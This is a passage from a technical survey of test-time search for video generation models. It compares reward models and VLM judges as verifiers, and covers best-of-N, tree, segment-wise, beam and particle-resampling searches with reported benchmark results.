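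He and colleagues also used VideoScore2 for best-of-5 selection with six older generators. The average of five VBench metrics rose for every generator, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. That average included the two consistency scores, smoothness and the two frame-quality scores, but not dynamic degree. For the generator AnimateDiff, subject consistency rose from 91.2 to 94.2 and smoothness from 94.1 to 96.6, while both frame-quality scores fell slightly. Selecting either steadier videos or videos with less motion would produce this pattern.

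### How often the models agree with people

Liu and colleagues tested reward models on two sets of human choices. GenAI-Bench contains about 1,900 pairs of clips, most of them from early generators and about two seconds long. VideoGen-RewardBench, which they built, has about 26,500 pairs of four- to six-second clips from newer generators. The table gives the percentage of pairs, excluding ties, in which the model picked the video people preferred. Guessing would score 50%. The VideoScore2 figures come from He and colleagues.

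| Model | Older clips, overall | Newer clips, overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 72.9 | 73.6 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 72.2 |
| VisionReward | 72.4 | 67.6 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| VideoScore | 71.7 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| VideoScore2 | – | 63.7 | 63.1 | – | 60.6 |

The last three columns refer to the newer clips. They understate the performance of VisionReward and VideoScore, because Liu and colleagues used each model's single total score for all three questions.

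VideoScore's fall from 72% to chance shows how quickly a reward model can become outdated. It was trained on short, low-resolution clips with obvious faults, and newer generators make different mistakes. VideoReward could have the same problem, since the newest generator in its training data, Kling 1.5, was released in September 2024. Researchers now use VideoReward to guide searches with Wan, which came out later.

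VideoReward's lead on the newer clips may be partly due to the benchmark, because the same team wrote the annotation guidelines for both. He et al. repeated the test and got almost the same result, 73.7%. On their own set of 500 graded videos, VideoReward's scores correlated with human grades at 0.46 for visual quality and 0.48 for text alignment.

Like VBench's human study, VideoGen-RewardBench mostly compares different generators, because its 4,923 videos include only about one for each combination of its 420 prompts and 12 generators. VideoReward's training pairs also come from different generators. A reward model can do well on such pairs partly by recognising the look of a stronger generator, but this does not help it choose among 16 clips from the same generator. This may be one reason VideoReward did not reliably find the best candidates in the Physics-IQ experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

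High agreement with people's choices does not prove that a model assesses motion either. DeQA-Score rates single images and cannot compare frames. He et al. averaged its ratings over each clip and found that it agreed with people's overall choices on the newer clips 67.9% of the time, more often than VideoScore2. Xu et al. report a similar result for PickScore, another image model, which scored 75.4% on the very short clips in GenAI-Bench, slightly above VisionReward's 74.4%. On six-second clips, PickScore fell to 61.6% while VisionReward reached 72.1%. Appearance is enough to predict most choices between very short clips, but motion matters more as clips get longer.

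### General models as judges

A general vision-language model such as Gemini can also grade a video without special training. The user supplies sampled frames, the prompt and a description of each criterion. He et al. compared three leading models of 2025 against VideoScore2 on their 500 test videos. The table gives the percentage of grades that exactly matched the human grade. Random guessing would score 20%.

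| Judge | Visual quality | Text alignment | Physical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.9 | 29.7 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.1 | 29.9 | 23.9 |
| VideoScore2 | 50.1 | 43.9 | 39.1 |

Exact matches are a strict test, because a judge that always graded one point too low would match no human grades while ranking every video correctly. But the general models' correlations with human grades were also low, from 0.13 for GPT-5 on visual quality to 0.33 for Gemini on text alignment. VideoScore2 had the advantage of training on grades from the same annotators, and newer general models may do better.

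Xu and colleagues tested earlier models on more specific questions. On questions where guessing would score 50%, GPT-4o scored 69% on the amount of motion, 62% on physics, 59% on whether objects keep their shape and 58% on stability. Selecting clips with such a judge could easily let through deforming limbs, because it often misses changes in shape. After training on human answers, VisionReward reached 72% on shape but only 65% on stability.

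These judges are also slow and expensive to query thousands of times during a search. Oshima and colleagues therefore used them indirectly, choosing the weights of their six VBench metrics to match the judges' ratings. They treated those ratings as correct, though they noted that the judges agree only modestly with people. Errors accumulate over these two steps. If the weighted metrics have a correlation of 0.5 with a judge, the judge has a correlation of 0.5 with people, and their errors are unrelated, then the metrics have a correlation of only 0.25 with people. In the simple model by Jiang and colleagues, searching with those metrics would capture a quarter of the available improvement.

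### Sampled frames and still videos

VideoReward and VideoScore2 both sample two frames per second, or ten frames from a five-second clip. If a hand briefly grows a sixth finger between two sampled frames, the score doesn't change, and jerky motion can look the same as smooth motion. The VideoScore2 paper argues that most faults last longer than half a second. Its experiments with higher sampling rates gave mixed results. Giving the finished model eight frames per second lowered its correlation with human grades for physical consistency from 0.53 to 0.42, perhaps because it had been trained on two. In a smaller experiment, training on four frames per second instead of two raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.64, but training on eight gave no benefit.

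Reward models can also favour still videos, as VBench's consistency metrics do. *NoisEasier* (2026), which optimises a video's starting noise against several rewards, reports that rewards from vision-language models often push the generator towards static content because this maximises the alignment score. *NoisEasier* adds a separate reward for motion that discounts camera movement.

*A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026) trains four reward models on a newer backbone, Qwen3.5. Two score the aesthetics of videos and single images, and two score how well videos and single images match the text. None is specifically for motion, although motion quality is one of the three aspects in the paper's human evaluation.

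### Physical plausibility

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and VideoScore2 all agreed with human grades least often on physical consistency. The VideoPhy2 benchmark includes a test set of 3,396 videos that humans graded for physical consistency, and its developers trained an evaluator to do the same grading. He et al. found that this evaluator's grades had a correlation of 0.30 with the human grades, compared with 0.18 for VideoScore2 and 0.02 to 0.05 for three image models that rate single frames.

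The order was reversed on He and colleagues' own test videos, with 0.53 for VideoScore2 and 0.25 for the VideoPhy2 evaluator. Each model did better on data similar to its training set. Both may have learned more about which visible faults their own annotators marked down than about how objects should move. He and colleagues suggest that judging physics may require a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, but they leave this to future work.

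### Scoring a video before it is finished

Many searches save computation by dropping weak candidates early, so the verifier has to score estimates of the clean video before denoising is finished. In *Verifier Matters*, Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether these early scores predict the final ones. They generated videos with Latte and CogVideoX in 50 steps, scored the clean estimate at 15 points during generation, and correlated the scores at each point with those of the finished videos.

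| Share of steps completed | VideoReward, Latte | VisionReward, Latte | VBench metrics, Latte | VideoReward, CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The third verifier is the weighted combination of VBench metrics from Oshima and colleagues. With Latte, dropping candidates after 5% of the steps is no better than dropping them at random. CogVideoX forms a recognisable video sooner, so its early scores are more reliable. Baraldi and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the verifiers' training on finished videos, which look nothing like the heavily corrupted early estimates of the clean video.

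To address this, they fine-tuned VideoReward on unfinished videos. For each generator, they produced 1,000 pairs of videos, each pair sharing a prompt but starting from different noise. The original VideoReward scored both finished videos in a pair, and its preference on each of the three questions became the label for the unfinished versions, so no new human judgements were needed. On 120 validation samples from Latte, fine-tuning raised the correlation between the score after 15% of the steps and the final score from 0.09 to 0.50. After 30% of the steps, it lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59, so the benefit is limited to the earliest steps. For CogVideoX, it raised the correlation after 5% of the steps from 0.18 to 0.47.

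Baraldi and colleagues then used the fine-tuned verifier for the first 30% of the steps with Latte and the first 10% with CogVideoX, and the original verifier for the rest. For Latte, the table shows beam search, which repeatedly branches the best candidates, with 1,200 NFE, enough to generate 24 ordinary videos. CogVideoX's sampler does not allow branching, so the table shows successive halving, which starts many videos and repeatedly drops the worse half, with 200 NFE. The prompts come from MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos, and from three of DEVIL's motion grades. All values are VideoReward scores.

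| Prompts | Latte, no search | Original verifier | Fine-tuned verifier | CogVideoX, no search | Original verifier | Fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | −1.91 | 0.15 | 1.18 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.03 |
| DEVIL, static | −2.20 | −0.14 | 0.45 | 1.47 | 2.30 | 2.49 |
| DEVIL, medium | −1.82 | −0.34 | −0.09 | 0.79 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| DEVIL, high | −2.68 | −1.21 | −0.90 | −0.41 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

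Fine-tuning raised the score in all eight cases, and in 10 of the 12 combinations of budget and prompt set for beam search with Latte. The size of the gain is uncertain. On MSR-VTT, the fine-tuned search scored 1.18 with 1,200 NFE but only 0.83 with 2,000, so chance differences between runs may be large. Early scoring helped least with vigorous motion. On DEVIL's high-motion prompts, plain best-of-N with CogVideoX scored 0.42 with 200 NFE and 0.82 with 300, while the fine-tuned halving search scored 0.31 and 0.53.

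The larger problem is that VideoReward supplied the training labels, guided the search and measured the result. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning helps a search find videos that VideoReward rates highly, but not whether people would prefer them. Any bias VideoReward has towards particular kinds of video also passes into the fine-tuned verifier, which can then favour those videos from the first steps.

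Liu and colleagues trained a small reward model to score noisy latents directly, as *LatSearch* also proposes, which avoids decoding them. For training, they added the same noise to both videos in a pair and assumed that people's preference between them would stay the same. Videos steered towards better motion with this model beat unsteered ones on the motion score in 74.6% of comparisons. With a version trained only on clean latents, the figure was 38.6%, worse than no steering. The assumption about preferences becomes less plausible as the noise increases, because at t = 1 nothing of either video remains.

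## Choosing among complete videos and growing a video frame by frame

The simplest search generates every candidate video to the end, so it never has to score an unfinished one. In *Video-T1*, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind VideoReward) call this random linear search. They test it on six generators and compare it with Tree-of-Frames, which builds a video frame by frame and drops weak versions along the way.

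### Best-of-N over starting noise

Random linear search is best-of-N with a different starting noise for each candidate. Its computation grows in proportion to N. Saini and colleagues measured 68.3 seconds for a clip from the smallest Wan model, so 30 candidates would take about 34 minutes on one GPU. The candidates are independent, so 30 GPUs could finish them in just over a minute, but the total computation would be the same.

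Each additional candidate helps less than the one before. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, where scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 2 candidates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. For 4, 8, 16 and 30 candidates, the figures are 1.03, 1.42, 1.77 and 2.04. Generating 8 candidates therefore provides about 70% of the improvement that 30 would. With an imperfect verifier, the gains are smaller but level off in the same way.

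Best-of-N also makes no use of rejected candidates. He, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling* that this wastes computation, because many low-scoring videos fail in only one respect.

### How Tree-of-Frames works

Tree-of-Frames rejects a video based on its opening frames, before generating the rest. This requires an autoregressive generator, because a model that generates all frames together, such as CogVideoX, never has a finished opening that the search could keep while varying later frames.

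The search proceeds in four steps:

1. A language model splits the prompt into descriptions of the opening scene, the action and the expected ending.
2. The generator starts N first frames from different noises. While a frame is still partly noisy, a verifier judges whether it is clear enough to assess and, if so, whether it is likely to become a good image. The search abandons unpromising frames. It scores the others on content, such as the number of objects, their colours and their positions.
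3. The generator extends the surviving openings. The verifier now looks for the described action, continuous and stable motion, and plausible physics.
4. For the final frames, the verifier judges overall quality and how well the whole clip matches the prompt. The search returns the clip with the highest total.

A branch's total is the sum of its scores so far. After each step, the search drops branches that score below average, which removes about half of them. When it moves from one stage to the next, it can give each surviving branch two continuations with different noise, so that it still has branches to choose from in later stages.

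The tree search generates fewer frames than best-of-N because it prunes candidates early. Suppose a video has 16 frames and the search starts with 8 candidates. Best-of-N generates 8 × 16 = 128 frames. The tree generates 8 first frames, 4 second frames, 2 third frames and then one frame at a time, for a total of 27, plus a few for the extra branches. In general, the number of frames generated grows with N + T instead of N × T, where T is the number of frames in the video. This holds only if branching is rare. If every branch split in two at every step, the splitting would cancel out the pruning, and the number would again grow with N × T.

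This schedule narrows 7 candidates to a single opening after about three steps, and from then on the search chooses only between extra continuations of that opening. Most of the selection therefore depends on the first few frames, which is a drawback because they show the content of a scene but very little of its motion.

The verifier's instructions about motion are also in tension. In an illustration of the method, the verifier rejects a clip partly because it lacks the motion the prompt requires. But Liu and colleagues intend the final stage to limit artefacts from excessive motion, and this could favour clips with less motion.

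### What Video-T1 tested and found

Liu and colleagues tested search on six generators with 0.6 to 5 billion parameters. Three denoise all frames jointly and three are autoregressive. They used VisionReward, VideoScore and the general vision-language model VideoLLaMA3 as verifiers, both separately and combined by averaging their rankings. They ran random linear search on all six generators with up to 30 candidates. They ran Tree-of-Frames on the autoregressive ones with up to 7 starting frames, using the combined verifiers. They measured the results with VBench.

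| Generator | Type | VBench total, no search | VBench total, with search | Change in quality score | Change in semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | Joint | 81.61 | 84.42 | +1.57 | +7.79 |
| CogVideoX-2B | Joint | 80.91 | 83.89 | +3.09 | +2.56 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Joint | 79.76 | 81.65 | +0.55 | +7.24 |
| Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) | Autoregressive | 81.61 | 86.51 | +3.39 | +10.95 |
| Pyramid-Flow (SD3) | Autoregressive | 81.72 | 85.31 | +2.10 | +9.59 |
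| NOVA | Autoregressive | 78.56 | 79.80 | +1.20 | +1.40 |

For the autoregressive generators, the table shows whichever of the two searches scored higher. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that both converge to similar scores, but the 86.51 for Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) may not come from the tree search.

For four of the six generators, the semantic score rose much more than the quality score. With CogVideoX-5B, the metric for showing several requested objects together rose from 62.11 to 84.47. Best-of-N is well suited to correcting omitted objects, because the generator omits an object from some clips but not from others, and a vision-language model can usually detect the omission.

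Liu and colleagues conclude that larger generators benefit more from search. NOVA, a lightweight model, did gain the least, but CogVideoX-2B gained slightly more than CogVideoX-5B, so size does not explain the whole pattern. They also report that, with search, the 2-billion-parameter Pyramid-Flow approached or exceeded single samples from the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo on many VBench metrics.

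The tree search used about a third as much computation as random linear search. For Pyramid-Flow (FLUX), it took 1.62×10⁷ GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations), compared with 5.22×10⁷ for random linear search, and the savings for the other two autoregressive generators were similar. If the larger figure covers all 30 candidates, the tree search used about as much computation as generating 9 complete videos. The claim that it reaches the same final quality is less certain, because the measurements stop at 7 starting frames and the rest of the published curve is extrapolated.

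### Why the gains level off

For every generator, the VBench total rose with the number of candidates and then flattened, partly because of diminishing returns from extra samples and partly because some metrics neared their maximum. Pyramid-Flow (FLUX), for example, scored 99.69 out of 100 for showing the requested object.

The verifier imposes a further limit, which Liu and colleagues measured by using VBench itself to choose among the candidates. Since VBench also grades the results, no other verifier can be expected to score higher on the same videos, so the resulting curve is a ceiling on the VBench score. The gap between this curve and another verifier's shows how much VBench score that verifier loses by disagreeing with VBench. A verifier below the ceiling could still be choosing better videos, if VBench's own choices score well because of weaknesses in its metrics.

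Motion smoothness and temporal flickering improved little. Liu and colleagues suggest that current generators cannot control movement precisely enough, and that vision-language models are poor at assessing flicker. A verifier that receives only a few frames per second would miss most of the flicker. Both metrics also tend to start close to their maximum, leaving little room to improve.

Search cannot find something the generator never produces. For the prompt "A person is clapping", Pyramid-Flow did not generate convincing hand movements no matter how many candidates the search tried.

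The paper and its supplement give no value for dynamic degree in their tables or written results, although the VBench total includes it. The published quality scores are compatible with either an increase or a decrease in motion. A 20-point drop in dynamic degree would have lowered the quality score by about 1.5 points, less than half of the net gain for Pyramid-Flow (FLUX), and improvements in consistency and frame quality could have offset it.

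### How errors accumulate in long videos

Generators usually make longer videos one segment at a time, starting each segment from the end of the previous one. *Stable Video Infinity* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error in this process. Within a segment, small mistakes at each denoising step add up to a slightly wrong result, which is barely visible in a short clip. The next segment then starts from a flawed frame, which makes the model's predictions worse, and the two errors reinforce each other. If every segment added one unit of error and enlarged the inherited error by 20%, the total after ten segments would be about 26 units, compared with 10 without that enlargement.

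Some remedies do not involve a verifier. *InfinityEdit* (2026) lists several that change the training, such as corrupting the past frames or having the model continue from its own output. *Goodbye Drift* (Bendel, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) changes the order of generation for video-to-video tasks. Its method first creates widely spaced anchor frames and then fills the gaps between them, so errors can build up only between neighbouring anchors.

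Another remedy is to search during generation, selecting a good segment before the next one builds on it. This can take far less computation than best-of-N. Suppose a video has ten segments, each with an 80% chance of being sound, and one bad segment ruins the video. Only 11% of complete videos are sound, so best-of-N needs an average of about 9.3 attempts, or 93 segments, to find one. A search that checks every segment and replaces the bad ones needs an average of 12.5 segments. This calculation assumes a perfect verifier, but a real one will sometimes accept a flawed segment, and the flaw will carry into everything after it.

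### Searching one segment at a time

*ScalingNoise* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps two or three partial videos and tries 5 or 10 starting noises for the next part of each. It denoises each candidate by one step and scores the resulting estimate of the clean frames. The score is almost the same as VBench's subject consistency, except that it compares the new frames with an anchor frame from an earlier, finished part of the video instead of with the opening frame.

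With FIFO-Diffusion, a method for making long videos with short-clip models, the search raised subject consistency from 90.26 to 93.14, compared with 91.26 for best-of-5. This is weak evidence of better videos, because the score guiding the search measures nearly the same thing as subject consistency. Yang and colleagues also report background consistency, motion smoothness, flickering and imaging quality, but not dynamic degree, which measures motion, so a frozen clip could do well on all five reported metrics.

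Another of their experiments shows that this concern is justified. Some of the candidate noises came from DDIM inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards to find noise that would recreate earlier frames. Using only these noises gave the highest subject consistency, 93.27 compared with 92.64 for random noise, but Yang and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the range of motion, so they mixed four kinds of noise. However, human raters preferred the method's videos to those from best-of-N, and in a test on videos of human actions it achieved a better Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) than the other methods. FVD compares the statistics of generated and real videos, so a general loss of motion should worsen the score.

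Choosing among ten noises for a 16-frame clip took 12 seconds when each was scored after one step, and 478 seconds when all ten were fully denoised. The final subject consistency was almost equal, at 97.71 and 97.87 respectively. But the comparison does not include a randomly chosen noise, so it does not show how much either method helped. Baraldi and colleagues found that scores from the first few steps can be no better than chance, which is a reason for caution about one-step scoring.

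Another choice in a search over segments is how strictly to follow the scores. Cong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Test-Time Scaling Improve World Foundation Model?*, studied this with Cosmos, an autoregressive model that predicts how a driving scene continues. Their guiding score combined consistency between frames with aesthetic quality. One search always kept the highest-scoring continuation. Another kept several partial videos, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to exp(score/τ), where a larger τ gives lower-scoring candidates a better chance. The table shows FVD (lower is better) on two collections of driving scenes.

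| Method, 4-billion-parameter Cosmos | FVD, nuScenes | FVD, Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 637.1 | 120.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 599.1 | 120.0 |
| Highest score at each step, 16 samples | 616.9 | 121.1 |
| Random selection by score, 16 samples | 590.3 | 120.5 |

On nuScenes, always following the highest score did worse than best-of-N, probably because a segment that scores well can still lead to a poor continuation. On Waymo, none of the searches made much difference. With four samples, following the highest score also lowered all four grades from VideoScore, which the search did not use. The visual quality grade, for example, fell from 3.86 to 3.68. The drop disappeared with 16 samples, so it may have been chance.

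VideoScore's grade for the amount of motion rose slightly under best-of-16, from 3.86 to 3.89, so there is no sign in this experiment that the search favoured still videos. The grade is weak evidence, though, because all four VideoScore grades changed almost together, and this one may not measure motion separately from the other qualities. In 1,885 side-by-side judgements, 12 people often preferred videos from the small model with search to a single video from the 12-billion-parameter version.

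### Streaming generators

Search takes less compute with streaming models because they need few denoising steps, roughly four per chunk according to *Stream-T1* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whereas ordinary video diffusion needs many. *Stream-T1* uses LongLive, a streaming model derived from the smallest Wan 2.1 model. Its search keeps K partial videos, generates M versions of the next chunk for each, and selects the best K of the K × M results. An image reward model scores the new frames individually, and a video reward model scores the last ten chunks together. The weight of the image score increases as the video gets longer, up to a fixed limit. The paper explains that without this limit, too much weight on individual frames would cause repetition and stagnation. Repetitive or stagnant videos can also score well on VBench's frame-quality metrics.

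*Stream-T1* also changes the generator's inputs. It partly copies each chunk's starting noise from the noise that produced the previous selected chunk, and it uses the scores to decide which old chunks stay in the model's memory. The table shows results for 30-second videos from 128 prompts.

| Method | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness | Imaging quality | VideoReward, motion | VideoReward, text |
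|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongLive | 97.90 | 98.78 | 68.99 | −0.002 | 1.073 |
| Best-of-N | 98.13 | 98.86 | 69.34 | 0.062 | 1.160 |
| Beam search | 98.28 | 98.90 | 69.05 | 0.165 | 1.159 |
| Stream-T1 | 98.43 | 99.03 | 69.10 | 0.226 | 1.170 |

Most of the improvement in the motion score came from selecting chunks. Removing that component lowered the score from 0.226 to 0.014, while removing the noise or memory component lowered it to 0.176 or 0.188, respectively. But the motion score comes from VideoReward, which Tu and colleagues list among the models that guide the search, so it is not an independent check. The gains in consistency and smoothness are small, and a slight loss of motion could also produce them. The paper does not report dynamic degree, which measures the amount of motion.

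### Restarting from the last correct frame

Searches over segments work best when the verifier can identify exactly where a video goes wrong. *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (Jun, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that solve puzzles, such as mazes, so that a program can check every move against the rules. The search keeps the frames before the first wrong move and regenerates the rest. With a budget of 20 generations, it solved 81% of hard mazes, compared with 60% for best-of-20. On key-and-door puzzles longer than any in the training data, it solved 22.7%, compared with 0.7%. Best-of-N did badly because failures cluster near the start. In 73% of its failed maze videos, the first mistake came in the first fifth of the path, so each new attempt had to get past the same difficult part.

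The generator, a version of Wan 2.2, normally denoises all frames jointly from a single starting image, so Jun and colleagues had to fine-tune it to continue from a longer opening. Supplying only the last correct frame repaired just one of 40 mazes that the full method had repaired, because one frame contains no information about motion.

A video can also open correctly and still be impossible to complete successfully. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a legal move can trap a box permanently. Starting with eight fresh attempts instead of two raised the Sokoban success rate from 76.5% to 82.7%. Exact rules leave a search little to exploit, but ordinary text-to-video prompts have no such rules. A reward model such as VideoReward rates a clip as a whole and does not identify the frame where it went wrong.

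## Beam search and particle resampling during denoising

When a generator denoises all frames of a clip together, a search must score latents that are still partly noise if it is to drop weak candidates early. Most methods first estimate the finished video from these latents, then score the estimate.

### Estimating the finished video

The cheapest option is the one-step clean estimate, x̂₀ = x_t − t·v, which takes one call to the generator. It comes from rearranging the mixing formula used in training:

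x₀ = x_t − t·(ε − x₀)

Many combinations of video and noise give the same latent, so training teaches the network to predict the average of ε − x₀ over all of them, and this average is v. The clean estimate is therefore an average too:

x̂₀ = E[x₀ | x_t]

The estimate x̂₀ is the average of the clean latents that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. Tweedie's formula, usually written with the score s, gives this average as x̂₀ = (x_t + t²·s)/(1 − t).

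Early estimates are blurry because they average over the videos a latent could still become. If a very noisy latent could become either a dog running left or a dog running right, the estimate looks roughly like two faint dogs. No finished video will resemble this, so a verifier trained on finished videos may give it almost any score. Each denoising step rules out some possibilities, which sharpens the estimate.

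Blur is only part of the problem. A search needs to know how good a latent's possible endings are, and Oshima and colleagues start from the exact formula for this value:

V(x_t) = α·log E[exp(r(x₀)/α) | x_t]

Here r is the verifier score and α is the weight of the penalty for departing from the generator's normal behaviour. If half of the possible endings score 0, the other half score 4 and α = 1, then V is about 3.3. This is higher than the average score of 2 because the target distribution gives more weight to high-scoring endings. Computing V exactly would require finishing many videos from every latent, so in practice a search makes two approximations. It replaces V with the average score of the endings, then replaces that with the score of the average ending, r(x̂₀). In the example, the average ending could score below 0 even though no possible ending does. Both approximations become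 accurate late in denoising, when only one ending remains possible.

The averaging could also favour videos with little motion. A moving subject blurs because its position can vary across the possible finished videos, while a still scene looks much the same in all of them and stays sharp. A verifier that rewards sharp frames would then give the candidate with less motion a higher score early on, even if both finished videos would have scored the same.

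### Greedy search and beam search

Greedy search is the simplest way to use these scores. At each denoising step, it adds K different random noises to the current latent, scores the clean estimate of each version, and keeps only the best-scoring version. Free²Guide (Jaemin Kim, Bryan Kim and Jong Chul Ye, 2024) searches this way with large vision-language models, but only during the first 5 to 10 steps.

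Greedy search keeps only one latent at a time, so if an unreliable score leads to a bad choice in the third step, every later candidate descends from that choice. Concentrating the search on the first steps helps because they settle the layout of the scene, but the scores are also least reliable there.

Diffusion Latent Beam Search, the method of Oshima and colleagues, keeps several latents, called beams:

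1. The search draws B latents of pure noise.
2. It denoises each beam by one step and adds K different random noises to the result, which gives K·B candidates.
3. It computes a clean estimate for each candidate, decodes it to pixels and scores it.
4. It keeps the B candidates with the highest scores as the new beams and returns to step 2.
5. After the last denoising step, it returns the finished video with the highest score.

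With one beam (B = 1), this is greedy search. A wrong score matters less when B is larger, because the better candidate only has to rank among the top B. But if the budget K·B is fixed, more beams mean fewer continuations (K) for each beam. With budgets of 16 and 32, results were best when K was about a quarter to a half of the budget, which leaves two to four beams.

The method needs a sampler that adds noise at every step. Oshima and colleagues use the fully random setting, η = 1, for Latte and a stochastic solver for Wan. Reducing η lowered the final scores, presumably because the continuations then differ less. Searching during all 50 steps gave substantially higher scores than searching during only some of them.

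Another way to steer a latent is to compute the gradient of the verifier's score, which shows how to change the latent to raise that score. This requires a differentiable verifier. It also takes a lot of memory, because the program has to backpropagate the score through the decoder for every frame. Generating a video with Latte took 16.3 GB of memory, and beam search with lookahead took 38.9 GB. DAS, a gradient-based method, ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card.

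### Looking a few steps ahead

Beam search can get a sharper estimate by using a lookahead. It runs a short, deterministic denoising process of T′ steps from each candidate, then decodes and scores the result. If 30 steps remain and T′ = 6, the lookahead covers them in six jumps of five steps each. The first jump still relies on a blurry average, but it moves only part of the way. The network then predicts again from a less noisy latent, which is compatible with fewer videos. In the dog example, the lookahead usually settles on one direction. The search uses the result only for scoring and continues from the original noisy candidate.

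On Latte, even two or three lookahead steps did much better than the one-step estimate. Scores rose until about six steps, and 20 steps gave no further benefit. On the smallest Wan model, the gains also stopped at about six. Oshima and colleagues prove that the lookahead's error, measured against the deterministic ending, shrinks in proportion to 1/T′. But the actual search adds new noise at every later step, so even a perfect lookahead shows only one possible ending. This may be why longer lookaheads stop helping.

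Lookahead multiplies the calls to the generator. Over 50 steps, the count is

NFE = 50·(B + K·B·T′)

Beam search with two beams, four continuations per beam and six lookahead steps needs 50 × (2 + 48) = 2,500 calls, which matches the published figure. Best-of-64 needs 3,200. The table shows the guiding score, a weighted combination of VBench metrics, for full-length clips.

| Method | CogVideoX-5B, NFE | CogVideoX-5B, score | Wan 2.1 1.3B, NFE | Wan 2.1 1.3B, score |
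|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 50 | 0.429 | 50 | 0.313 |
| Best-of-64 | 3,200 | 0.474 | – | – |
| Best-of-128 | 6,400 | 0.478 | 6,400 | 0.357 |
| Best-of-256 | – | – | 12,800 | 0.360 |
| Beam search, K·B = 16 | 1,200 | 0.481 | 1,200 | 0.357 |
| Beam search, K·B = 32 | 2,400 | 0.490 | 2,400 | 0.371 |
| Beam search with lookahead, K·B = 8 | 2,500 | 0.497 | 2,500 | 0.373 |
| Beam search with lookahead, K·B = 16 | 4,900 | 0.517 | 5,000 | 0.393 |

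Best-of-N has almost stopped improving at these sizes. With Wan, doubling the candidates from 128 to 256 raised the score by only 0.003, and beam search matched best-of-128 with less than a fifth of the calls. For the same number of calls, lookahead raised the score only from 0.371 to 0.373 with Wan and slightly more with CogVideoX.

NFE understates how much computation beam search needs. A search with eight candidates decodes and scores about 400 clean estimates over the 50 steps, while best-of-64 decodes 64 videos. Since decoding and scoring take up most of the running time, a lookahead adds little to it, which is a better argument for lookahead than the NFE figures. Oshima and colleagues also compared the methods by running time with Latte, and beam search still outperformed best-of-N. In their main experiments they tried several combinations of K and B and reported the best, which gives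 beam search a small advantage because best-of-N has no such setting to tune.

A higher guiding score does not guarantee a better video, so the human comparison matters more than the scores. Raters preferred videos from beam search with lookahead (2,500 NFE) to videos from best-of-64 (3,200 NFE) for every model and prompt set. Both searches used the same guiding score, so the preference must come from the search method. But there were only three raters, and the clips were short, with 17 frames for CogVideoX and 33 for Wan.

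VideoScore, which did not guide the search, gave similar results. On MSR-VTT captions, beam search with a budget of 8 raised Latte's grade for visual quality from 2.32 to 2.50 and for consistency over time from 2.01 to 2.27. The grade for the amount of motion fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.88. It was the only one of the five grades that did not improve, even though the guiding score included a reward for motion. Oshima and colleagues also tested searches guided by a single metric, which produced less balanced videos.

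### Weighting and resampling particles

Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring candidates and has no built-in limit on how far it departs from the generator's normal output. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead aims to sample from the target distribution described earlier, which multiplies the generator's probabilities by exp(λ·r). Here λ equals 1/α, so a larger λ means stronger selection. SMC runs k particles in parallel, gives each a weight at certain steps, and draws a new set of k particles at random in proportion to the weights. This usually copies promising particles and drops weak ones, but a weak particle always has some chance of surviving.

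Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, developed a flexible version called Feynman–Kac steering. The weight at step t comes from a function called a potential, G_t, which can depend on the particle's whole history. The potentials only have to satisfy one condition:

G_T · G_{T−1} · … · G₀ = exp(λ·r(x₀))

The product of the potentials over the entire path has to equal the factor in the target distribution. Any potentials that satisfy this condition converge to the same distribution as the number of particles grows, but with only four particles, the choice of potentials matters a great deal.

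If every potential is 1 except the last, the search finishes all its videos before selecting, much like best-of-N. To select earlier, it can use r_t, the score of the clean estimate at step t. The difference potential rewards improvement since the previous step:

G_t = exp(λ·(r_t − r_{t+1}))

Multiplying these along a path cancels all the intermediate scores. Only the final score remains, along with the score at pure noise, where the clean estimate is practically the same for every particle. The maximum potential rewards the best score the particle has had so far:

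G_t = exp(λ·max(r_T, …, r_t))

Here nothing cancels, so the last potential, G₀, has to divide out all the earlier ones to meet the condition.

The table shows one resampling step with four particles and λ = 3. Each particle's expected number of copies is four times its share of the total weight.

| Particle | Previous score | Current score | Difference: weight | Difference: expected copies | Maximum: weight | Maximum: expected copies |
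|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 8.17 | 2.91 | 14.88 | 0.96 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 36.60 | 2.36 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 6.05 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.65 | 4.48 | 0.29 |

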